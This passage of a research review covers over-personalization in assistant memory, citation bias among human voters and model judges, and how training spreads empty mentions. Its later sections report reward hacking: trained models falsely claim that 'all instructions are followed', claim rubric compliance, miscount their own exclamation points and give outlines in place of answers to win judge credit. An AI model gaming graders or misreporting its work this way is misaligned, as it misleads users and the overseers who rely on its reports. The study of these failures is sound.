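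Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, infers from the user's wording how to use her preferences. For each way of using them, a model writes the question the user would probably have asked if she had wanted that. Someone who wanted energetic music at bedtime, for example, would probably have said so. The method ranks the options by how closely these imagined questions match the real one, ranks them again by how plausible each option is given the user's preferences, and picks the option whose two ranks have the lowest sum.

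Feng and colleagues also tested RP-Reasoner on failures from a commercial assistant, where it handled every preference correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 48% for an ordinary prompt. Reminding the model to check relevance lowered the figure to 13%, although the same reminder made almost no difference on RPEval's own questions. Developers can't rely on such an instruction to make a model more selective.

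### What memory systems add

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, looked at the software that stores facts and retrieves them for the model. Their benchmark has 1,700 questions for 20 users, in three categories:

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | 418 | A software engineer asks what to do with a visiting six-year-old nephew. |
| Sycophancy | 400 | A user who never studied abroad asks if the assistant remembers hearing about it. |
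| Repetition | 882 | A user who works from home asks several different questions about productivity. |

A judge model scores each reply on the first two. The repetition score is 1 minus the average similarity between replies to related questions, so an assistant that keeps returning to the same hobby scores low.

The researchers tested six models, each without memory and with four memory systems. Adding memory lowered the overall score by between 26.2% and 61.1%. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with the simplest memory system and 38.0 with MemU, which writes summaries of the user.

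Some of this drop follows from the design. A model without memory has no stored facts to mention, so it can hardly fail the irrelevance questions. Human reviewers also kept a question only if memory had made a model's reply to it inappropriate. The benchmark therefore shows how systems handle questions known to cause problems, but gives little indication of how often those problems occur in ordinary use. The irrelevance score also doesn't distinguish a reply that mentions the engineer's job in passing from one that suggests a weekend of coding lessons for the nephew.

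Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems retrieved facts even when none of the stored facts were relevant. The models then gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention is the weight a model gives to earlier tokens as it writes. High attention to the retrieved text is a plausible cause of over-personalization, but it doesn't prove that the memory changed the answer.

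Better retrieval would solve only part of the problem. When a basketball player asks how a friend can recover from a muscle pulled while jogging, his sports history is close to the topic, though the question isn't about him. The researchers tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model replied. Some raised the OP-Bench score by up to 20%, but often made the model worse at recalling facts it needed, by up to 8.5% on another test. The methods that preserved recall raised the OP-Bench score by at most 6.7%.

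Newer models may be better at leaving out needless personal details. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues' *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), published in August by researchers at Meta and two universities, follows 200 artificial users across social media, chatbots and a calendar. The researchers built these users from more than a million records of real social media activity and used GPT-5.5 to fill in their personalities and histories. Five of the tasks test whether a model leaves out details it shouldn't mention. For instance, a hotel recommendation shouldn't bring up the user's interest in facial surgery.

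The table gives scores out of 100 for three of these tasks and the average for all five. Each model received the user's entire history, typically about 400,000 tokens, in its first setting and a few thousand tokens of notes or retrieved memories in the others.

| Model and setting | General question | Sensitive event in the history | Personal details now unwelcome | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
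| GPT-5.5, full history | 85.2 | 64.2 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.5, written notes | 77.9 | 63.1 | 73.2 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.5, retrieved memories | 74.9 | 58.4 | 76.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | 75.1 | 38.0 | 59.7 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, written notes | 78.0 | 60.2 | 70.7 | 77.0 |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may face an "over-personalization tax" as they get better at using personal context, especially with added memory. The results support this for GPT-5.5 but not for Gemini, which over-personalized less with notes than with the full history. The results don't contradict OP-Bench, because every model tested had some access to the user's past.

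The restraint tasks were also easier for these models than most of the others. The best system overall, Claude Opus 4.8 working as an agent, averaged 77% on the five restraint tasks, compared with 53.7% on the whole benchmark. It scored 9.8% on recommending posts that suited a user's underlying motives.

### Should the assistant say what it has assumed?

One of PersonaMem-v3's checks, where it applies, automatically fails a reply that makes its personalization too explicit, as in "I know you like X". This rule is reasonable if such phrases make users uncomfortable, but it also removes one way for users to find out what the assistant has assumed.

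A good argument for mentioning stored facts explicitly is that users can correct any that are wrong or out of date. OpenAI's example of stale memory is a user who has returned home from Singapore and asks for takeout that is still open. The assistant gives the time in Singapore and lists restaurants there, so the mistake is obvious. An outdated assumption about her budget or health could affect the advice without her noticing.

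The software developer Simon Willison complained in 2025 that ChatGPT was in effect compiling a dossier on him and applying it to every future chat. Axios quoted him as worrying that his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes would affect his prompts when he was trying to work. If ChatGPT mentioned this detail whenever it influenced a reply, he would know when to object.

Mentioning personal details helps users correct mistakes only if the assistant used those details. If it credits facts it didn't use, the user will correct details that had no effect on the answer, while the ones that did stay hidden. OpenAI's account of its memory system includes an example of a useful mention, in which a user asks what to buy for automatic flash underwater. Without memory, the assistant gives a long compatibility checklist. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two kinds of flash, then recommends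 a specific trigger and explains that it will work with only one of the flashes. If the user has since sold the camera, they can tell from the first line that the recommendation no longer applies.

It is often more natural to use a personal detail without mentioning it. A friend who knows that the runner is vegetarian can book a suitable restaurant without saying why. Repeated reminders become tiresome, and a mention can expose something private if someone else is looking at the screen. Zhang and colleagues' raters gave almost no extra credit for explicit mentions, which also favors leaving them out. But they were rating replies meant for other people, so they had no reason to value the chance to correct a mistake.

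Whether an assistant mentions a personal detail should probably depend on how likely the detail is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. An assistant can suggest a chickpea curry without explaining that it remembers a user's diet, but if it bases advice about iron tablets on last year's blood test, it should tell the user.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell users

OpenAI partly avoids the choice by showing personal context outside the reply. According to its help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, a list called Sources may appear below a personalized answer. The list can include past chats, saved memories, files and emails, and users can sometimes mark an item as relevant or not relevant. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the reply. As with citations, the list's value depends on whether the items in it contributed to the reply.

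Users can also select "Don't mention this again" for a remembered fact, which reduces future references to it but doesn't delete its source. Under the same heading, the page suggests telling ChatGPT not to *use* the information, as if the two requests were the same. The runner may be tired of hearing about her marathon but still want advice that takes it into account. Or she may have dropped out and want the marathon to stop affecting her advice, but she couldn't tell from fewer mentions whether it had.

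The October 2026 Model Spec distinguishes using context from mentioning it, since it instructs models not to "use or mention" context just because it is available. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the Spec's new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how memories and conversations should inform the model's understanding of what people want.

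An older ChatGPT instruction may have been less careful, restricting what the model could acknowledge more clearly than what it could use. In *Memory don't work*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user posted what appeared to be the hidden text that introduced the user's profile to the model. It described the profile as irrelevant to 99% of requests and instructed the model to acknowledge it only when a request was directly related. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the text. If it is genuine, a model could have followed it while still adapting its answers to the profile without mentioning it.

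Willison's *Claude Memory* describes an early version of Claude's memory, from 2025, in which each conversation started with no profile and Claude searched old chats only when the user asked. Users therefore knew when their history might affect a reply. Claude's newer memory carries facts from one chat to another, and users can view, edit or delete them by topic, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude's new memory feature solves my biggest AI frustration*. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a rule on when Claude should mention these facts.

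## Why human raters and machine judges reward visible attention

Whether an assistant brings up a stored fact depends partly on what its graders rewarded during training. A common explanation for empty mentions is that graders can see a mention much more easily than they can see use. The argument has four steps:

1. Checking whether a reply used a piece of context takes time, or information that the grader doesn't have.
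2. A mention is visible as soon as the grader reads the reply.
3. Replies that mention a piece of context usually use it too.
4. A grader in a hurry therefore gives credit for the mention, even when the reply didn't use the context.

The first step is almost obvious, as the six page references in the runner's summary showed, and the second is obvious. The other two need evidence.

### Is a mention evidence of use?

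Suppose an assistant writes 100 replies and uses the runner's profile in 60 of them. It mentions the profile in 54 of those 60 and in 8 of the other 40. A grader who credits every mention will be right in 54 of 62 cases, or 87%, which is good for a check that takes a second. If the assistant later mentions the profile in all 100 replies but still uses it in only 60, the same grader will be right only 60% of the time. In this invented example, crediting mentions is sensible at first but becomes less reliable as the assistant mentions the profile more often without using it.

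The third step can also be true without helping the grader, because a mention is evidence of use only if it is rarer in replies that don't use the context. In Abbas and colleagues' tests with altered dates, most answers followed the passages, so a grader who took every citation as a sign of use would usually have been right. But the larger models also attached a citation to at least 89% of the answers they gave from memory, so their citations did little to show which answers used the passages.

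### Visitors to Search Arena

The best-known evidence that people reward citations for their own sake comes from *Search Arena*, by Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025). They added a search mode to Chatbot Arena, the public site for comparing models, and collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes in seven weeks.

To find out which features went with winning, they extended the usual formula for pairwise preferences:

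P(A beats B) = σ(*s*_A − *s*_B + Σ β*ₖdₖ*)

Here *s* is the general strength of the model that wrote each reply, *dₖ* is the normalized difference between the two replies in feature *k*, and βₖ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. βₖ was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations, so visitors tended to vote for longer replies and those with more citations.

The researchers then checked whether the citations supported the claims in the replies. A language model split each reply into claims, compared each with the page it cited, and labeled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two replies were otherwise equal, a one-unit lead in either would raise a reply's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant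 effect.

This is what the argument predicts, but the result has some weaknesses. Because downloading pages was difficult and model calls were expensive, the researchers checked the citations in only about 800 conversations. A modest preference for supporting citations could have escaped notice in a sample of that size. (The cost also bears out the argument's first step, since even a team with an automated checker couldn't afford to check everything.)

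The two coefficients also count pairs of a claim and a citation, so a reply with three more irrelevant citations has three more claims as well, and visitors may have wanted the claims. The positive coefficient of 0.27 therefore doesn't prove that they were rewarding the citation markers. The similarity of the two coefficients is better evidence that they were, because visitors who checked the cited pages should have preferred replies whose pages supported the claims.

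Some of the apparent reward for citations is probably a reward for searching. Perplexity's sonar-pro won 63.9% of its comparisons on average when it could retrieve a lot of text and 57.6% when it could retrieve less, and models that retrieved more also cited more. In another test, Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary arena with and without search, and hid the citations so that they wouldn't sway the votes. The two versions did about equally well overall, but visitors preferred the searching version for factual questions, and they could only have been responding to the text.

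The visitors also favored replies that cited programming sites, community platforms such as Substack, and social media, and disfavored replies that cited Wikipedia. After reading some of the losing replies, the researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date, as when someone asked for sports news. A visitor can judge that from the site's name without opening the page.

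### Researchers reading about research

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, ran a similar contest for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. In their regression, the coefficient was 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim. The number of citations hardly mattered (0.039).

Several things differed from Search Arena:

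| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Who voted | Anyone who visited the site | Mainly researchers, 102 of them in the first phase |
| Preparation | None | An hour of training in the first phase |
| Questions | Anything the visitor wanted to know | Scientific literature |
| Sources | Each system ran its own search | Both models received the same 30 passages |
| Layout | As the model wrote it | Plain text in a uniform format |
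| Poor citations | Irrelevant and contradicting ones counted separately | Both counted together |

The last row makes the negative coefficient harder to interpret. The combined figure could be negative even if voters ignored irrelevant citations, as long as they penalized contradictions severely. Zhao and colleagues conclude that voters clearly prefer relevant, correctly attributed citations. That may be right, but we can't tell from their numbers how voters treated citations that were merely irrelevant.

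Expertise is the most natural explanation for the difference. The researchers may have checked more citations, or they may have known enough to recognize a wrong claim without checking. Models often cite poorly when they have nothing to support a statement, so a voter who marks down dubious statements will also tend to mark down poor citations. An expert may also recognize "Li et al. 2025" at a glance and know that the paper is about something else.

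The SciArena votes were fairly consistent. When a second expert in a related field judged the same pair, the two agreed 82% of the time, and voters who saw a pair again after at least two weeks repeated their choice 94% of the time. In Search Arena, three experts agreed with the visitors' votes 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The visitors may still have chosen well, because only they knew what they wanted when they asked the question.

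None of this shows that haste was the cause. Neither regression includes how long voters took or whether they opened a link, so the claim that they were in a hurry is an inference from who they were. A direct test would show people the same reply with its original citations, with random ones or with none, and record what they clicked.

### The same votes in another regression

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and found that researchers preferred fewer citations. Zhao and colleagues had found a slight preference for more. The two results are compatible because the regressions estimate different things.

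Hou and colleagues separate the number of citations from their diversity, which they measure as entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of a reply's citations that go to source *i*. A reply that cites eight papers once each has eight citations and an entropy of 3. If it cites each of the eight papers twice, it has 16 citations, but the entropy is still 3. With diversity held constant, a higher count therefore mostly means citing the same papers again. When one reply's lead in the count grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. The same increase in diversity raised it by 1.8 points. Adding a ninth paper would raise both measures, so neither figure alone says whether it would help.

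Hou and colleagues also control for how much of a reply's content is missing from the competing reply. After that adjustment, the SciArena voters showed no significant preference for longer replies, although the original analysis had found one. This suggests that content explains at least some of the apparent preference for length. The measure of content is crude, though, because it estimates how much two replies overlap in meaning, not whether the extra material is useful.

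The second set of votes, from the ResearchQA collection, is much smaller, with 169 comparisons. The 31 annotators, who had doctoral-level training, again preferred varied sources and fewer citations overall. They also marked down replies whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. A mismatch means that "[7]" appears in the text with no seventh entry in the list, or the reverse. Both hurried and careful graders could notice that without opening the sources, so the result isn't evidence that people penalize citations that don't support the claim.

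All 169 comparisons were also between the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one of them made more of these slips and also wrote worse answers for other reasons, the slips would seem more harmful than they were.

### Judges that can't open the sources

A human grader can look something up, but many judge models receive only the question and the replies. Zhao and colleagues gave judges 2,000 pairs of replies from SciArena in this form, and the best judge, OpenAI's o3, chose the reply researchers had preferred 65.1% of the time. Some judges did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. These models all have successors now, but a better model would still receive the same replies with no sources attached.

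Hou and colleagues compared four open judge models with people on the same pairs of replies. The table shows how many percentage points a reply's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other reply in each feature grows by one standard deviation.

| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied sources, SciArena | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
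| More citations in total, SciArena | −3.5 | −2.1 | Not significant | Not significant | −12.8 |
| More varied sources, ResearchQA | +11.7 | +7.8 | +8.8 | Not significant | Not significant |

On the larger set, all four judges gave about three to four times as much weight to variety of sources as people did, although they couldn't tell whether any of the sources was relevant. But Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically to grade replies, strongly preferred fewer citations, so an assistant that cited the same papers repeatedly would lose points with it.

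The researchers also changed the reference lists in ResearchQA but not the replies themselves. Shuffling the words in the titles, or replacing the years with wrong ones, lowered all four judges' preference for the reply with the altered list by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title linked to a different paper, lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was significant for two of the judges. Swapped links would be the more serious fault for a reader who wants to check a claim, because they lead to the wrong paper.

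Every judge also penalized wrong past years more than future years, which are plainly impossible. A judge checking whether the references were valid should do the opposite. The judges may have penalized past years more because an earlier year makes a source look out of date. Hou and colleagues leave open how much, if at all, validity affects the judges' decisions.

### Fake citations in 2024

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six judges from an earlier generation of models for what they call authority bias. They asked a judge to compare two answers, had a language model add an invented source to one, and asked the judge again. Because the judges' outputs were partly random, the researchers also repeated the original question unchanged.

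| Judge | Same verdict on a plain rerun | Same verdict after adding a fake source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 points |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 points |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 point |

GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict in 15% of cases with a fake source, but almost as often when nothing had changed (middle column). The fake-source test had only 150 pairs, so that small difference could be chance, as could Claude's five-point difference, but ChatGPT's 24-point difference could not.

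The percentages count changes in either direction, so they don't show how often the fake source helped. Ye and colleagues give examples in which the judge openly preferred an answer because it had a citation, and they treat this as the typical case. Invented books and quotations affected the judges more than invented web addresses did. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 to look for biases before judging, both detected the problem in 84% of cases.

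Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found a broader version of the same weakness. They altered a model's replies and had GPT-4o mini judge them against another model's. Changing an important fact in each reply lowered the model's score by 13%, making the replies much shorter lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic by 96%. The judge's instructions listed correctness first and told it not to favor longer replies.

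The comparison is somewhat unfair, because sarcasm affects every line of a reply and the factual error affects only one. But a hurried grader would miss the error in a long answer, while anyone would notice the sarcasm without looking for it.

All the judges in these two papers are obsolete, so the reported percentages are weak evidence about current judges. The experimental method is more useful. Changing one visible feature and leaving the rest of the answer alone shows how much that feature affects a judge's verdict, which the regressions on votes can't show.

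### What judges say about their verdicts

A judge's explanations might reveal whether it rewards mentions. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this approach by adding a sentence of made-up background after each pair of answers, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author." They then swapped the labels and measured how much more often the judge chose an answer when it had the favored label, and how often the judge's written reasons referred to the label.

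Labels about who wrote a text changed the judges' verdicts but almost never came up in their explanations. Given pairs of short stories, Gemma 3 chose a story 45 percentage points more often when it was labeled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model. It mentioned authorship in 1.5% of its explanations, and no judge in the experiment did so in more than 2%.

The title is too sweeping, however, because some judges did admit to the influence of other labels. Qwen3-235B's results on factual questions include all four combinations of mention and use:

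| Label | Change in verdicts | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 or in 1950 | 32 points | 57% |
| Older or younger author | 17 points | 0% |
| Black or white author | 3 points | 46% |
| Male or female author | 2 points | 0% |

The judge used the author's age without mentioning it, and often mentioned ethnicity although it hardly affected the verdicts. With 100 pairs of answers, the change of two or three points for ethnicity may well be due to chance. It is also a net figure, so a few verdicts could have moved in each direction. Even so, a developer who relied on the judge's written reasons would worry about ethnicity and overlook age.

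The labels had larger effects on average when the judges compared stories than when they compared factual answers, and the judges mentioned the labels less often with stories. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on shortcuts when the standard is open-ended. Ye and colleagues also found stronger biases on a preference dataset than on factual questions, and suggest that one reason may be that the paired answers in the preference dataset were closer in quality. Both patterns would fit the argument's first step, since a judge that can't easily tell which answer is better has more reason to use other visible cues.

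The experiment still differs from the runner's summary. Its labels were outside the answers, where a judge might reasonably take them as information from the person running the test. An assistant that writes "based on your report" is making the claim about itself, and a judge might trust that less. Developers have also since replaced most of the six judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku.

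### Judging how a reply uses personal facts

A judge has to decide whether a personal fact should have mattered and then whether it did. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 conversations in which a user's earlier remarks either still apply to a new request or no longer do. In one, a user first insists on online-only options and later says a mix of online and in-person is better. For each conversation, the researchers wrote one reply that uses the history correctly and one with a single error, and kept the two similar in style, detail and accuracy.

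The judges saw the whole conversation and one reply at a time. They had to say whether the reply used the history properly, gave too little weight to something that applied, or used something that didn't apply. Two people did the same for 100 of the conversations:

| | Neglected facts detected | Misplaced facts detected | Outdated or wrongly weighted facts detected | Correct replies flagged as errors |
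|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1.0% |

People were much better at noticing when a reply neglected something the user cared about. Kimi detected more misplaced facts, but it also raised far more false alarms. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.6 but couldn't publish its separate results, so a stronger judge may already exist.

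The judges often noticed an error but misidentified it. In 26.6% of replies that neglected a relevant fact, they said the reply had used a fact it should have left out. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation barely improved their detection of errors, so finding the fact was apparently not the main difficulty.

One type of error in the benchmark is similar to mentioning a fact without using it. The reply acknowledges a preference and then plays it down, as an assistant might by telling the runner, "I know you don't eat meat, but a little chicken won't hurt." Three of the four judges flagged these replies in 86% to 93% of cases. The same three flagged only 50% to 66% of replies that left the preference out entirely.

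This suggests that a mention doesn't automatically satisfy a judge, but these were easy cases because the problem was visible in the reply itself. The judges flagged about 71% of them even without seeing the earlier conversation. "Since you're training for a marathon, try chickpea curry" contains no such clue. The benchmark doesn't include replies that mention a fact approvingly and then give the same answer anyone would get, so it doesn't show how judges would score them.

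Liu and colleagues also had judges score the correct and faulty replies separately, without asking what was wrong with them. The correct reply scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, the two tied in 35.9%, and the faulty reply scored higher in only about 1%. When judges saw both replies side by side, they chose the correct one 89.0% of the time. So the judges often failed to see a difference until they could compare the two replies.

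Comparing two replies helps only if one of them is better. If both open by mentioning the user's marathon and then recommend the same curry, the comparison doesn't show that a reply written without the user's profile would have recommended it too.

Missing context can also make judges too harsh. When the researchers removed the parts of the conversation that justified a personal detail, the share of correct replies that judges flagged as errors rose by 55.2 points, compared with 2.0 points when they removed the same amount of unrelated conversation. A judge told to look for misused personal facts may assume that a fact doesn't belong if it can't see where the fact came from. The effect could be quite different if the judge only has to decide whether the reply "takes the user's diet into account", because that wording implies that the diet is relevant, and a greeting that mentions it seems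 to meet the requirement.

### When a mention earns credit by itself

The fourth step of the argument holds for some graders and not for others. Among people, the best evidence for it comes from Search Arena, where members of the public voted on answers to their own questions and rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. It fits the SciArena researchers less well. It also fails for the raters who compared personalized replies for Zhang and colleagues, since they gave almost the same scores whether or not a reply mentioned a fact about the user. People may be more impressed by a page number, which looks checkable, than by "since you're a vegetarian", which only repeats what the user already knows.

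Machine judges have different biases. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave lower scores to responses that explicitly mentioned personal facts, while several open models gave them higher scores. Skywork gave lower scores for extra citations but higher scores for varied sources, which it couldn't read. A developer can't use results from one judge, or one kind of mention, to predict the results for another.

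An empty mention is most likely to raise a reply's score when the grader sees only that reply, can't open the source, and has no firm standard for a good answer. Rubric items such as "cites the report" or "considers the user's goals" make this worse, because the mention then seems to be what the developer wanted. The mention is less likely to raise the score when the grader knows the subject, when the rest of the reply contradicts it, or when the grader can compare the reply with a better one. For example, a grader who saw both summaries would easily notice that the showy summary recommends red meat, while the silent summary includes lentils and a tablet trial.

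## How training turns mentions into a habit

Giving credit for one empty mention of context is a small mistake. But a judge may score millions of replies during training, and each round makes the higher-scoring wording slightly more likely. Empty mentions spread more when the judge often scores them as real use of the context, and when it is hard for the model to earn the same credit by actually using it.

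### When a claim pays

Suppose the runner's rubric includes the criterion "reports the trial result". The judge gives credit with probability 0.9 if the summary contains the result, 0.6 if it only claims to ("I've included the key trial finding"), and 0.1 if it does neither. The model manages to report the result in half of its attempts. With these invented numbers, it can expect the following credit:

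| What the model does | Expected credit |
|---|---|
| Tries to report the result and claims nothing | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 |
| Only claims to have reported it | 0.60 |
| Tries, and claims success either way | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 |

More generally, let *a*, *b* and *c* be the judge's probabilities of giving credit for the content, for a bare claim and for neither, and let *p* be the model's success rate. The bare claim beats the honest attempt when

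*b* > *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as *p* < (*b* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Here the threshold is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. A model that reports the result in eight of ten attempts earns 0.74 honestly, so it gains nothing by switching to bare claims. Bare claims should therefore be most common where the task is hard for the model.

Adding a claim to an attempt raises the expected credit by (1 − *p*)(*b* − *c*). The gain shrinks as the model improves, from 0.25 at a success rate of 0.5 to 0.05 at 0.9, but it never becomes negative. A model that starts adding the claim while it is weak therefore gains no credit by dropping it later, even when the claim adds almost nothing.

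The judge in this example still rewards substance, so a model that claims success without trying scores *p*(*a* − *b*), or 0.15, lower than one that also tries. Claiming without trying scores higher only if trying lowers the score by more than that in some other way, for instance by making the reply too long. If the judge believes claims as readily as content, so that *b* equals *a*, any such penalty is enough.

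Training can reinforce only what the model already writes sometimes. A common method, GRPO, generates several replies to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If 1% of replies contain a certain claim, about 8% of groups of eight will include it at least once, compared with 83% if the claim appears in 20% of replies. A claim that is fairly common at the start can therefore spread much faster than a rare one.

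### "All instructions are followed"

In the training experiments in *AdvancedIF*, researchers at Meta gave Llama 4 Maverick a reward of 1 if a judge found that its reply met every criterion, and 0 otherwise. This reward is hard to get honestly, because a reply with a 90% chance of meeting each of seven criteria, independently, meets all seven only 48% of the time. In early experiments, the model began to add statements such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!"

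One teacher asked a model for number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, such as mentioning the number 5 and including a vegetable. Most of these notes were true, but the teacher had no use for them. The model then wrote that "revised joke 2 now mentions the number 3 explicitly", although the original already had.

Another user asked for a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation points. The researchers compared two models, one trained with an ordinary judge and one with a judge they had taught to match experts' verdicts. The ordinary judge scored 0.515 for agreement with the experts and the improved judge scored 0.728, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model trained with the ordinary judge announced a "total of 5 exclamation points", listed eight, and rewrote the invitation several times in the same reply.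 The model trained with the improved judge made no such claim, but its invitation contains ten exclamation points. In this example, training with the better judge removed the claim but did not get the model to follow the instruction.

These are selected examples, and the researchers don't report how often the claims appeared.

### Three replies in four

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, did count them. They trained small Qwen2.5 models to answer science questions, with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as the judge. Before reinforcement learning, each student model learned from a stronger teacher model that could see the rubric. The researchers compared two ways of teaching:

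- In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher wrote complete replies and the student learned to reproduce them.
- In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own replies. At each token, the teacher indicated how likely it considered each possible next token, and the student learned to match those probabilities.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers searched the replies for phrases claiming that the reply was correct or met the rubric. They had the same judge grade the flagged replies again, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion.

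| | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Original score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

One task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. The fine-tuned model's reply contained claims that it presented the derivation, was "at least 7000 words long" and "meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave it a perfect 1.000. The other model wrote out formulas and received 0.648. If a criterion did require 7,000 words, no reply could have met it, because the judge's input was limited to 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words. In the worked example's terms, *p* would then have been zero, and the model could only have earned the credit by claiming to meet the criterion.

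The fall from 0.830 to 0.404 is an average over all replies, including the quarter that the researchers didn't regrade. The flagged replies alone fell by about 0.57 on average, so the judge had been giving them more than half of the available credit for text that didn't hold up under stricter grading.

The researchers regraded only flagged replies. Only 1.7% of the other model's replies were flagged, so its score could hardly have dropped by more than 0.017 points. Its stable score in the table therefore doesn't show how its unflagged replies would have scored under the stricter instructions.

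A separate test gives a fairer comparison. GPT-4o-mini graded every reply to a fixed set of questions and had to disregard unsupported claims. The 7-billion-parameter models scored 0.815 after fine-tuning and 0.829 after distillation, and the 3-billion models scored 0.682 and 0.735. Distillation still scored higher, but by a much smaller margin. GPT-4o-mini may have missed many of the empty claims, since it could withdraw credit only when it was highly confident that a reply had substituted claims for content. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results. The flagged phrases clearly became common, but the measured drop in answer quality depends heavily on the grader.

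Once the phrases had spread, the reward could do little to remove them. For 41.2% of the questions, all eight of the fine-tuned model's replies received full marks. On those questions, the rubric score did not favor replies with a real derivation over replies that only claimed to have one.

### What the teacher's examples contributed

Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the claims began with the teacher. It was instructed to maximize the rubric score without mentioning the rubric or the scoring. A model trying to meet a list of criteria might well add that its answer is complete and clearly organized. The student learned from these replies without seeing the rubric, and reinforcement learning rewarded the phrases whenever the judge wrongly counted them as evidence. Distillation may have passed on fewer of these phrases because it gave the student no complete teacher replies to copy.

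The student's wording somewhat supports this explanation. A model that has never received a rubric is unlikely to write "meets the rubric criteria" unless its training examples contained something similar. Counting the teacher's replies that included such claims would be the most direct check, but the researchers don't report that number.

A second run supports the idea that the teacher's examples shape what the student exploits. The researchers asked the teacher to use the rubric to write a complete answer, but not to maximize its score. After reinforcement learning, the student often wrote instructions for writing an answer instead of the answer. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote that one should "provide a quantitative example" and "discuss the performance implications". The judge gave this outline 30 out of 30. By step 896, a simple rule for detecting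 outlines flagged 42.6% of replies, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Changing the instruction to the teacher changed how the student exploited the judge but didn't prevent it from doing so. The two runs can't show whether a teacher is necessary. The researchers also applied reinforcement learning to models that had learned from no teacher, but they don't report how many compliance claims those models made. In *AdvancedIF*, the claims appeared without this kind of preparatory training.

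### Rubrics that pay for presence

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward empty wording if that is all the criteria require. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) includes instructions for deliberately spoiling a rubric this way. One is to rewrite a criterion so that a reply can pass by "mentioning a term rather than being correct about it".

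Ordinary rubrics have a milder form of this problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Criteria that reward a reply for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. The researchers then compared Qwen2.5-7B's replies before and after training with a fairly reliable judge, GPT-OSS-120B:

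| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| No errors or contradictions | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoiding something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

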